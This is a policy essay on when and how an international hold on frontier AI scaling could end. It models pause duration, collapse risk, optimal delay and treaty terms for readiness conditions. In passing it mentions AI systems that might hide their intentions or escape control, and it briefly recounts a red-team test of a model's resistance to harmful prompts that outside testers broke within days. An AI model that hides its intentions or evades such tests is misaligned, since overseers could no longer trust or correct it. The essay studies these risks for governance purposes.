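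Matthew Barnett made the best-known version of this argument in 2023, in a debate among people worried about AI. (He is not the Barnett who co-wrote the proposal for a Halt.) *Pause For Thought*, a review of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts his main evidence: several temporary moratoriums became permanent, and some regulators became so strict that companies almost stopped building the things being regulated. For example, after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government announced a three-month suspension of its plan to keep nuclear reactors running longer. That summer it decided to close them all, and the last ones shut down in 2023.

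Barnett put the chance of an indefinite restriction on advanced AI at 10–50%. By "indefinite" he meant a delay of more than ten years with no fixed end date. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, so that delay would nearly qualify.

He expected governments to extend a pause by default, because nobody could prove that a new AI system was safe if it might be hiding its intentions. That problem arises when the condition is technical proof of safety. Some readiness conditions avoid it because inspectors can verify them, for example by counting respirators. But a requirement for public consent or a fair spread of power could be just as hard to satisfy.

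David Manheim, who favours a moratorium, was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He wasn't persuaded that governments would keep a policy in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. He is probably right, but the whaling talks stalled without any agreement that the policy was irrelevant, and talks over an AI hold could stall in the same way.

*Pause For Thought* also doubts that a pause could last, because governments would struggle to enforce it once people could train dangerous AI on a laptop. Its author tried a forecasting tool that predicted advanced AI by 2040, and even drastic limits on computing power delayed that date only to 2070. But the author notes that people a century ago would have thought it equally impossible for California to effectively ban building houses.

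PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* accepts that a pause could last too long, and recommends stating clearly in advance when development should resume. PauseAI's own condition is that people can build provably safe AI. Barnett doubted anyone could meet this standard within decades, and stating a condition clearly does little to prevent an indefinite pause if nobody can meet it.

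In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) describes how a pause could go on without anyone intending it to. He compares the decision to getting into cold water. A swimmer who means to go in keeps thinking "not yet", and officials could do the same each time the launch date came round. The people in charge could also change, and each new group could have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more worried about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. The arrangement that best prevents cheating may therefore also be the most prone to endless delay.

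### A sudden jump when the hold ends

Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a hold on training stronger models. If the parties then lifted the limit all at once, developers could put years of improvements, known as a compute overhang, into their next training runs. *Pause For Thought* explains that this is dangerous because gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in relatively simple systems, whereas after a big jump they would face a system much more powerful than any they had seen.

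Nora Belrose, an opponent of pausing whom PauseAI quotes, estimated the contribution from hardware. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.

Better algorithms could add far more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, the gain would be a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. With better hardware as well, the same money would go nearly a million times as far. The real figure would probably be much lower, because researchers find better algorithms partly by experimenting with large models, and companies would invest less in chips they couldn't fully use. Still, the calculation suggests that a freeze on hardware alone would leave most of the problem in place.

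PauseAI would pause relevant improvements in both hardware and algorithms, though it acknowledges that the pause on algorithms would be harder to enforce. It argues that the pause should last until people know how to build safe AI, including on more advanced hardware. That condition would deal with misalignment, but it wouldn't keep readiness tests valid. A hospital that could withstand attacks by a model slightly above the ceiling might be helpless against one trained with a thousand times as much effective computing power.

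Raising the ceiling in steps would spread out the jump, but Belrose doubted that governments would have the patience for it. She expected political pressure to end the pause quickly to grow as countries outside it started catching up. Barnett instead expected people to see the jump coming and keep extending the pause to avoid it. Either could happen, and in both cases the problem gets worse the longer the pause lasts.

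### Why supporters of slowing fear going too slowly

Plan A's supporters also worry about delay. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart, as arms-control agreements have. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran within three years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. The two countries now have no agreed limits on these weapons for the first time in over 50 years (Messmer 2026, *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*).

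Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as two key obstacles to extending New START. China was not a party to the treaty. An AI agreement could similarly fail because of a war or a third country's weapons, even if inspectors had found no cheating by either side.

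Friedman reports that Plan A's own analysis gives the deal a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year and 73% over twenty years.

Cheating also becomes more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. Plan A estimates that a covert project using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A readiness condition that took fifteen years to meet could give such a project enough time.

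Meanwhile, training becomes more efficient. At the rates of improvement used in the overhang calculation, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about ten in five years. *Introducing Plan A* argues that once people can train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, each government would have to trust the other, because anyone could hide a few machines. Stopping these efficiency gains entirely might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

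Other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue during a delay, and stronger AI might help prevent them. The longer AI is delayed for alignment research, the smaller the risk from AI becomes and the larger these other risks become by comparison. The post concludes that this allows a delay of decades, but not centuries.

### How long would several conditions take?

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how extra conditions and the risk of collapse affect each other. Suppose each condition is met at a rate of 0.2 a year, independently of the others. The mean wait for one condition is then $1/0.2$, or 5 years.

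With five unmet conditions, five chances are running at once, so the first success comes at a rate of $5 \times 0.2 = 1$ a year, after a mean of one year. Four conditions are then left, and the next success takes a mean of 1.25 years. The remaining steps take 1.67, 2.5 and 5 years. For $n$ conditions the total is

$$T_n = 5\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

which comes to about 11.4 years for five.

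Now suppose the hold can collapse at any time, at a rate of 0.1 a year. While $k$ conditions remain, successes come at a rate of $0.2k$ and collapse at a rate of 0.1, so the chance that a success comes next is $0.2k/(0.2k+0.1)$. To meet every condition, the parties have to win this race at each step, which they do with probability

$$P_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{0.2k}{0.2k + 0.1}$$

The last column of the table instead uses a collapse rate of 0.065, which matches the 48% estimate for Plan A if serious impairment counts as collapse.

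| Number of conditions | Mean wait without collapse | Chance of meeting all before collapse (rate 0.1) | Chance of meeting all before collapse (rate 0.065) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 7.5 years | 53% | 65% |
| 3 | 9.2 years | 46% | 59% |
| 4 | 10.4 years | 41% | 54% |
| 5 | 11.4 years | 37% | 51% |

Under these assumptions, the hold is much more likely to collapse early than to last forever. With five conditions and a collapse rate of 0.1, there is a 63% chance that the hold collapses before all the conditions are met, and only about a 1% chance that it is still in force after 20 years with a condition unmet. Barnett's scenario requires both a condition that the parties almost never meet and a hold strong enough to last while that condition remains unmet.

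Whether a hold ends properly depends more on its slowest condition than on the number of conditions. If a single condition had a mean wait of 50 years, the parties would have a 17% chance of meeting it before the hold collapsed, less than half their chance with five ordinary conditions. One such slow condition in California's nuclear law has gone unmet for 50 years.

The wait is shorter when one event can meet several conditions. If one law gave a regulator its powers, required DNA screening and paid for respirators, the parties could meet three conditions on the same day. If a single event met all five conditions, the mean wait would fall back to 5 years and the chance of success would return to 67%. If the five formed two independent groups, each met by a single event, the figures would be 7.5 years and 53%. The wait can also grow longer when conditions compete for resources, for example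 if the same few experts have to prepare both the chip inspections and the cyber exercises.

The model also assumes that an unmet condition is as likely to be met in its first month as in any month of its tenth year. Real projects have a minimum duration and are more predictable after that. If each of the five conditions took exactly five years and people worked on them all at once, all five would be met in five years. The long mean wait comes from the chance that at least one condition takes much longer than expected, so the parties could shorten it by moving money and staff to whichever condition was furthest behind.

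### What delay would cost

About 62 million people die every year, and superintelligence might be able to prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 with it, because their death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy as long as

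$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure shows how much risk the promised benefits can outweigh, but it isn't a sensible limit for policy. The calculation uses only the average, so a plan that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would score just as well. It also counts only people alive today, and Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

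He goes on to ask how long it is worth waiting while AI becomes safer. Let $p_0$ be the initial chance that a launch kills everyone, $r$ the rate at which that chance falls, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom concludes that most of the best delays are modest, usually less than ten years.

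That conclusion depends heavily on the annual death rate, $m_0$. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% because the average person has about 40 years left. But 62 million deaths a year among 8.3 billion people is a rate of 0.75%. At a constant 2.5%, 22% of people would die within ten years, compared with about 7% at the present rate. The next table applies his formula with both death rates.

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay with a 2.5% death rate | Best delay with a 0.75% death rate |
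|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 30% | None | 3 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 30% | 3 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 30% | 6 years | 9 years |

The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because today's population would age during the wait and its death rate would rise. Even so, with a more realistic death rate, delays of around a decade look reasonable in cases where Bostrom's figure would imply waiting a few months or years.

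By a rough test that counts only deaths, a readiness condition that adds a year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In the waiting-time example, going from one condition to five added 6.4 years, so the four extra conditions would together have to lower that chance by about 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Good defences against pandemics might do that, but requiring every country to adopt an AI strategy almost certainly wouldn't.

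The threshold should be lower if stronger AI would prevent only some deaths, or if AI held at its current level could deliver many of the benefits. Plan A relies on the second possibility. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview with Kokotajlo, the economy would still roughly double every year under the slowdown. *Introducing Plan A* describes the choice as between a dangerous intelligence explosion in 2033 and cures for cancer in 2035. Waiting would mostly postpone economic gains, but it would not bring back people who died in the meantime.

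Waiting would hurt some people more than others. Bostrom points out that those who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. If voters had to approve each rise in the ceiling, a healthy majority could therefore choose a delay that people who are dying would not live through. But many old people would accept a longer wait for the sake of their grandchildren.

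Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would wait much longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching advanced AI against the yearly risk of other catastrophes. In such a model, people should keep waiting as long as another year reduces the AI risk by more than the other dangers add. Suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, the best wait is about 29 years. If they have a 0.5% chance, the best wait is about 14 years, which leaves an AI risk of 4.5% at launch. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

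In his more detailed model, Bostrom favours a late pause. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study the system itself, and to slow down within a few years. He advises moving quickly towards that point and then being ready to stop briefly.

Readiness work, such as stockpiling respirators and training inspectors, can start before superintelligence exists. If governments left it until the late pause, the pause would continue for years after the fastest safety research was over, while they waited for factories to produce equipment and parliaments to pass laws. Bostrom's model is therefore a good reason to start preparing now, whatever one thinks of his advice to develop AI quickly.

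### Pressure to declare the conditions met too early

In the waiting-time example, the hold lasts an average of 11.4 years, and for 5 of those years four of the five conditions have been met and only the last remains. During that time, developers would be losing money, patients would be demanding new treatments, and officials would have a strong reason to decide that the last condition was close enough to being met.

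Something similar happened the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters advised against flying in such cold weather because rubber seals might fail. After NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. A seal failed and the crew of seven died. The review process had worked until the managers' decision, since the engineers had noticed the danger and reported it, but the managers had too much reason to want to approve the launch.

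AI companies are under more financial pressure than the booster company was. Anthropic, for example, will have to sell a great deal of AI to pay for the computing power it has committed to buying. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026) argues that voluntary pledges won't slow companies down until safety failures hurt them more than racing ahead benefits them. A company that had to certify its own readiness would have the same incentive to race ahead, as would a government that wanted its companies to win.

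Pressure matters most when an agreement doesn't say who decides. One critic of the AI Futures Project objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would make all use of computing power visible but includes no decision procedures. Without such procedures, the party that most wanted to go ahead could declare that the parties were ready and challenge the others to object.

The waiting-time model can include this mistake. Suppose that only one condition is left, and that officials wrongly declare it met at a rate of 0.1 a year, the same as the rate of collapse. The chance that the parties really meet it first is then

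$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.1+0.1} = 50\%$$

with a 25% chance of a false declaration and a 25% chance of collapse. Speeding up the real work would reduce both dangers. If the parties met the condition at a rate of 0.4 a year instead of 0.2, their chance of success would rise to 67%.

Whether a hold is more likely to end too early or too late depends largely on who controls it. Rivals who expect each other to move soon would tend to resume too early, whereas a single body that had no competitors and would be blamed for any disaster would tend to wait too long. In late 2026, the companies and countries at the frontier are rivals of this kind. A strong international agreement would make them act more like a single body, but its members would still face pressure to resume from their own companies, voters and armies.

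## How could the conditions be written so that a hold can end?

Whether a hold ends too early or too late also depends on its wording, particularly on the terms that apply while the parties dispute whether they have met a condition. The most detailed work on this is a paper Finke presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026.

### Finke's assumptions and criteria

Finke assumes that the NATO states and China have signed a compute limit, and that some countries outside the agreement could also build frontier AI, though with far fewer resources. In this scenario, no signatory can switch off another's data centres, so a country that breaks the agreement mostly risks its reputation. The United States is assumed to be about seven months ahead of China. The signatories are assumed to fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also to expect it to speed up economic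 growth substantially. This last assumption is the furthest from the situation in late 2026, when the two main governments have agreed to little more than talks.

Finke judges conditions by four criteria. The parties can meet an accurate condition only if the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy only its wording or opponents try to keep the limit in place. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. A condition preserves sovereignty if each country keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes. It has precedent if earlier treaties successfully used something similar.

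Accuracy comes first in Finke's ranking, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The next table gives his grades for seven types of condition.

| Condition | How it would work | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The limit stays until all parties agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | The limit expires on a set date unless the parties extend it | Low | High | Medium | High |
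| Extraordinary events | A country may leave if events threaten its supreme interests | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | The parties raise the limit once safety research and society's defences are good enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | The parties agree on the limit now and the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | The parties raise the limit if AI does little harm under it | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
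| Global AI project | The parties raise the limit once they have set up a joint project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

Progress in preparedness is the only type of condition with a high grade for accuracy, because it concerns the danger itself, while a date or a count of incidents is only a stand-in. But preparedness gets a medium grade for verifiability because nobody can say exactly how much progress is enough.

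For example, the parties might require an AI system that resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours attacking such a system, and no one succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers let anyone try, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Parties that relied on the first test would have raised the limit by mistake.

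Counting incidents is easier, but a low count while AI is held at its current level might not show what stronger AI would do. Someone who wanted the hold to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

Which type is best depends on how the criteria are weighted as well as on the grades. Suppose a high grade is worth 3 points, a medium 2 and a low 1. If all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points, and progress in preparedness gets 8. If the criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, preparedness comes first with 23 points, and the time limit gets 19. Governments less afraid of AI than Finke assumes might therefore prefer a fixed time limit.

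### Five years to agree on the conditions

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none names criteria for voiding the whole treaty. The 1991 START treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons had a term of 15 years, with a possible five-year extension, and let either side leave on six months' notice. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, but a country may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It makes sense that the convention lacks criteria for ending the ban, since the countries that agreed to it didn't plan to start making biological weapons again once it became safe. A hold on AI is unusual because many of its supporters do want scaling to resume.

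With so little precedent, Finke recommends putting off the hardest part, which is setting the conditions for raising the limit. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation works them out. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society, so some of them would be readiness conditions. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also leave because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

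In the Vienna Convention of 1985, countries agreed to study the ozone layer but did not commit to cutting emissions. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke would adapt this model by setting the binding limit first and leaving the conditions for lifting it until later, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion.

Countries that want different outcomes may not agree on a list of conditions within five years, though that should be enough time to write one. The whaling commission failed to settle its inspection scheme in more than twice that time. Putting off the list also wastes time, because governments can't be sure what to prepare without it. If the parties agreed on the conditions in year five and then needed five more years to meet them, the hold would last ten years. Scher and colleagues doubt that a five-year pause would be long enough, though they think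 it might reduce the risk substantially.

### If the parties never agree

Extending Finke's agreement also requires the parties' consent. If they can't agree on either the conditions or an extension, the limit ends after five years, however dangerous AI still is. A country that wants to resume can therefore reject every proposal and wait. If it accepts one extension, it can do the same in year seven, because Finke doesn't provide for a second extension.

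Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, by contrast, the limits continue by default. The treaty has no end date, and changing its main terms requires a consensus of its Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would hold a review conference every three years, but either country could keep the limits in place forever by withholding its consent.

Under either default, one side benefits from a deadlock. Finke suggests that the parties could name a smaller group of signatories whose agreement would be enough, which would help if a minor member was holding out but not if the United States and China disagreed. Another option is a default that neither side likes much. For example, if the parties still disagreed after five years, the ceiling could double, then double again every two years until they agreed. Stalling would then do little for a country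 that wanted to race, and it wouldn't give any country a permanent hold. But the ceiling would rise on schedule whether or not the evidence supported it, so each rise would have to be small enough that people could recover from a mistake.

### How much notice a country should give

Clauses that let countries leave are common in treaties, as *Exiting Treaties* notes, and they can make countries more willing to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons. The option to leave insures a country in case others leave or circumstances change, and a long notice period protects it from another country's sudden exit.

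Finke bases his four-month wait on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so signatories that had to wait longer might lose their lead. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, falling at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 agreements.

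Four months' notice is probably shorter than necessary. An outsider would still have to train its model after finishing its data centre, while the signatories already have data centres. The fastest planned construction time Finke cites for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. A short notice period would also help a signatory that wanted to race, since it could plan its training run in advance, give notice and begin four months later.

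Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement and, during that time, to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. This would remove most of the reward for leaving, but the United States and China might refuse to sign on those terms, and nobody could easily force either to comply.

A long notice period can still be useful because governments change. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but its terms delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. President Biden rejoined, and the country was out for only 107 days. (It later withdrew again under Trump.)

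The parties could set the notice period for leaving at four months if an outsider is building a large enough data centre and 12 months otherwise. They could also respond to an outsider by raising the ceiling together, so that nobody had to leave.

### When a result is unclear

Suppose vaccine developers finish their drill in 95 days, within the 100-day target, but experts disagree about whether the first safety trial was good enough. It is then unclear whether the parties have met the condition.

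Under an all-or-nothing hold, the parties would have to choose between keeping every restriction and lifting them all. With a staged ceiling and a few conditions for each step, they could take a smaller step while developers repeated the drill. But if the ceiling is set in FLOP, AI can still advance during a delay as algorithms improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the parties want each step to multiply effective computing power by four. After one year, they could raise the ceiling by only a third. After two years, algorithms alone would have provided a ninefold gain, so the parties would have to lower the ceiling to keep to the planned step.

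If the parties to a hold raised the ceiling in stages, they would also need a plan for shutting down models that turned out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested. Meta, for example, promises to pause development of a model that seems to make a catastrophe possible while it investigates whether other barriers would prevent one. That is a cautious rule for an unclear result, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policy at only 50%, partly because Meta doesn't explain how it would withdraw a model already in use.

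A sunset clause favours resuming when there is doubt, because the restriction ends if nobody acts. Finke expects developers to prepare for the end date and companies to lobby over the renewal. A short term can still help persuade a country that is gaining power to join. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* treats sunset clauses as one way for states to make leaving an agreement easier or harder when they negotiate with a rising state. If China expected to catch up with the United States, it might accept unfavourable terms for five years but not for twenty.

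The sunset clause could also apply to a single condition instead of the whole hold. For example, the vaccine condition could lapse after six years unless the parties renewed it, so that one badly written test couldn't keep AI on hold for decades. The other conditions would still apply.

The parties could avoid arguing about results by requiring effort instead. For example, they might have to run ten vaccine drills and publish what they learned, whether or not any drill succeeded. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models something similar for an AI company. A regulator shifts computing power to safety research but sets a deadline for every capability milestone. In the main version, the company takes this computing power from its customers and does much of the safety work early. A chance of catastrophe that would otherwise be 75% falls to 51%, and one that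 would otherwise be 25% falls to 14%. Effort helps a lot in this model but still leaves a risk that few people would accept, so requiring it makes more sense as a condition for a small step than for superintelligence.

The parties would also have to choose whether the pass mark applies to the average score or to each condition. Suppose a country's true score is 75 out of 100 on each of five conditions, the pass mark is 70, and test scores vary randomly around the true scores with a standard deviation of 10. The country has an 87% chance of passing on its average but only a 16% chance of passing all five conditions. Another country with true scores of 90 on four conditions and 20 on the fifth would usually pass on its average, despite having almost no defence in one area. A better rule is to require an average of at least 70 and a score of at least 50 on each condition. The first country would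 then pass about 85% of the time, and the second would almost never pass.

### Speed limits in place of a halt

A speed limit slows AI progress without stopping it, so readiness affects how fast AI improves, and no condition has to be met for progress to resume. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes this as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. If the vaccine drill gave an unclear result, the parties could keep the current speed and repeat the drill.

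In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies use no more than 15% of their computing power for research that makes AI more capable. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

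In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (writing as elifland and romeo, 2026) say that, leaving politics aside, they would combine a cap on AI R&D compute with a waiting period before deployment, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect later.

Simple limits like these also avoid many disputes about safety. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises plans that halt a company only when auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. The decisions would rest on contested judgements, as Lifland also expects, and pressure to continue would probably get dangerous models approved. The auditors could also hold AI back for too long. For now, Westover prefers fixed rules, such as banning the use of models less than six months old in AI research.

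The objection to any speed limit is that developers who approach a dangerous level of capability slowly will still reach it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car and not just slow down. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic would release six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would then add at most 84 days. Even Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, and Lifland's modelling suggests a much shorter delay, probably because developers would keep working with their older models while they waited.

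It therefore makes sense to limit the speed of scaling while mistakes are recoverable and to halt at the point beyond which they might not be. The parties could do both by slowly raising a ceiling on AI capability but keeping it below superintelligence until they have met a stricter set of conditions.

### Sorting the conditions by step

The parties to such an agreement would have to decide when each condition must be met. A condition should be met before the next step if that step would add to the danger and people can pass a test at the held level of AI. It can be met later, but before superintelligence, if much stronger AI would cause most of the danger or if the test would take too long to justify delaying a small step. Governments should still pursue goals that have no clear end point or mainly concern reversible harm, but the hold shouldn't depend on them.

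| Required before the next step | Required before superintelligence | Pursued but not required |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find hidden chips in a trial search | Developers pass the 100-day vaccine drill | Broad agreement on how to share AI income |
| A warning quickly reaches someone who can stop a model, and the order works | Important users install security fixes in time, and whole regions withstand cyberattacks | Formal verification of all critical software |
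| DNA suppliers refuse disguised orders | Auditors find planted loyalties, and no company or country has a decisive lead | Clean air in most shared buildings |
| Health officials detect a practice outbreak and can deliver respirators | Legislatures consent and fund oversight for several years, with government consent in China | |
| Hospitals and power grids withstand a model slightly above the ceiling | | |

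The waiting-time model can show how much the sorting matters. Suppose people work on all twelve goals at once, and each of the five in the first column takes a mean of 2 years, each of the four in the second takes 5, and each of the three in the third takes 20. These times are invented. If condition $i$ has a mean wait of $m_i$ years, the chance that people have met every condition on a list by year $t$ is

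$$P(t) = \prod_i \left(1 - e^{-t/m_i}\right)$$

The next table shows what this means for the first rise in the ceiling, with the same 0.1 yearly rate of collapse as before.

| What the parties require before the first rise | Mean wait | Chance of getting there before the hold collapses |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 37 years | 9% |
| The nine in the first two columns | 11 years | 39% |
| The five in the first column | 4.6 years | 65% |

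Most of the reduction comes from no longer requiring the three slowest goals. Moving four more conditions to a later step brings the first rise forward by another six years. All nine conditions would still have to be met before superintelligence.

More steps would take somewhat longer, because people would have to repeat tests such as the hospital exercises with each stronger model. If the parties raised the ceiling six times, at least a year apart, and only the sixth rise allowed superintelligence, the mean wait for superintelligence would grow from 10.8 to 12.4 years. That seems a short delay in exchange for five chances to notice a problem.

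Some conditions are hard to assign to a column. If DNA screening took a mean of 5 years instead of 2, because suppliers in many countries needed new laws, the mean wait for the first rise would grow from 4.6 to 6.6 years. Moving screening to the second column would shorten the wait to 4.2 years. The move would be reasonable only if the first rise gave beginners no noticeable help with biology, which the parties could check by repeating the laboratory trial with a model just above the ceiling.

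The sorting also suggests a change to Finke's plan. The parties could agree on the conditions for the first step when they sign, and leave only the conditions for superintelligence to the new organisation. Governments would then know what to work on from the first day. With these invented times, they would have about a two in three chance of meeting the first five conditions within Finke's five years, compared with one in ten for all nine.
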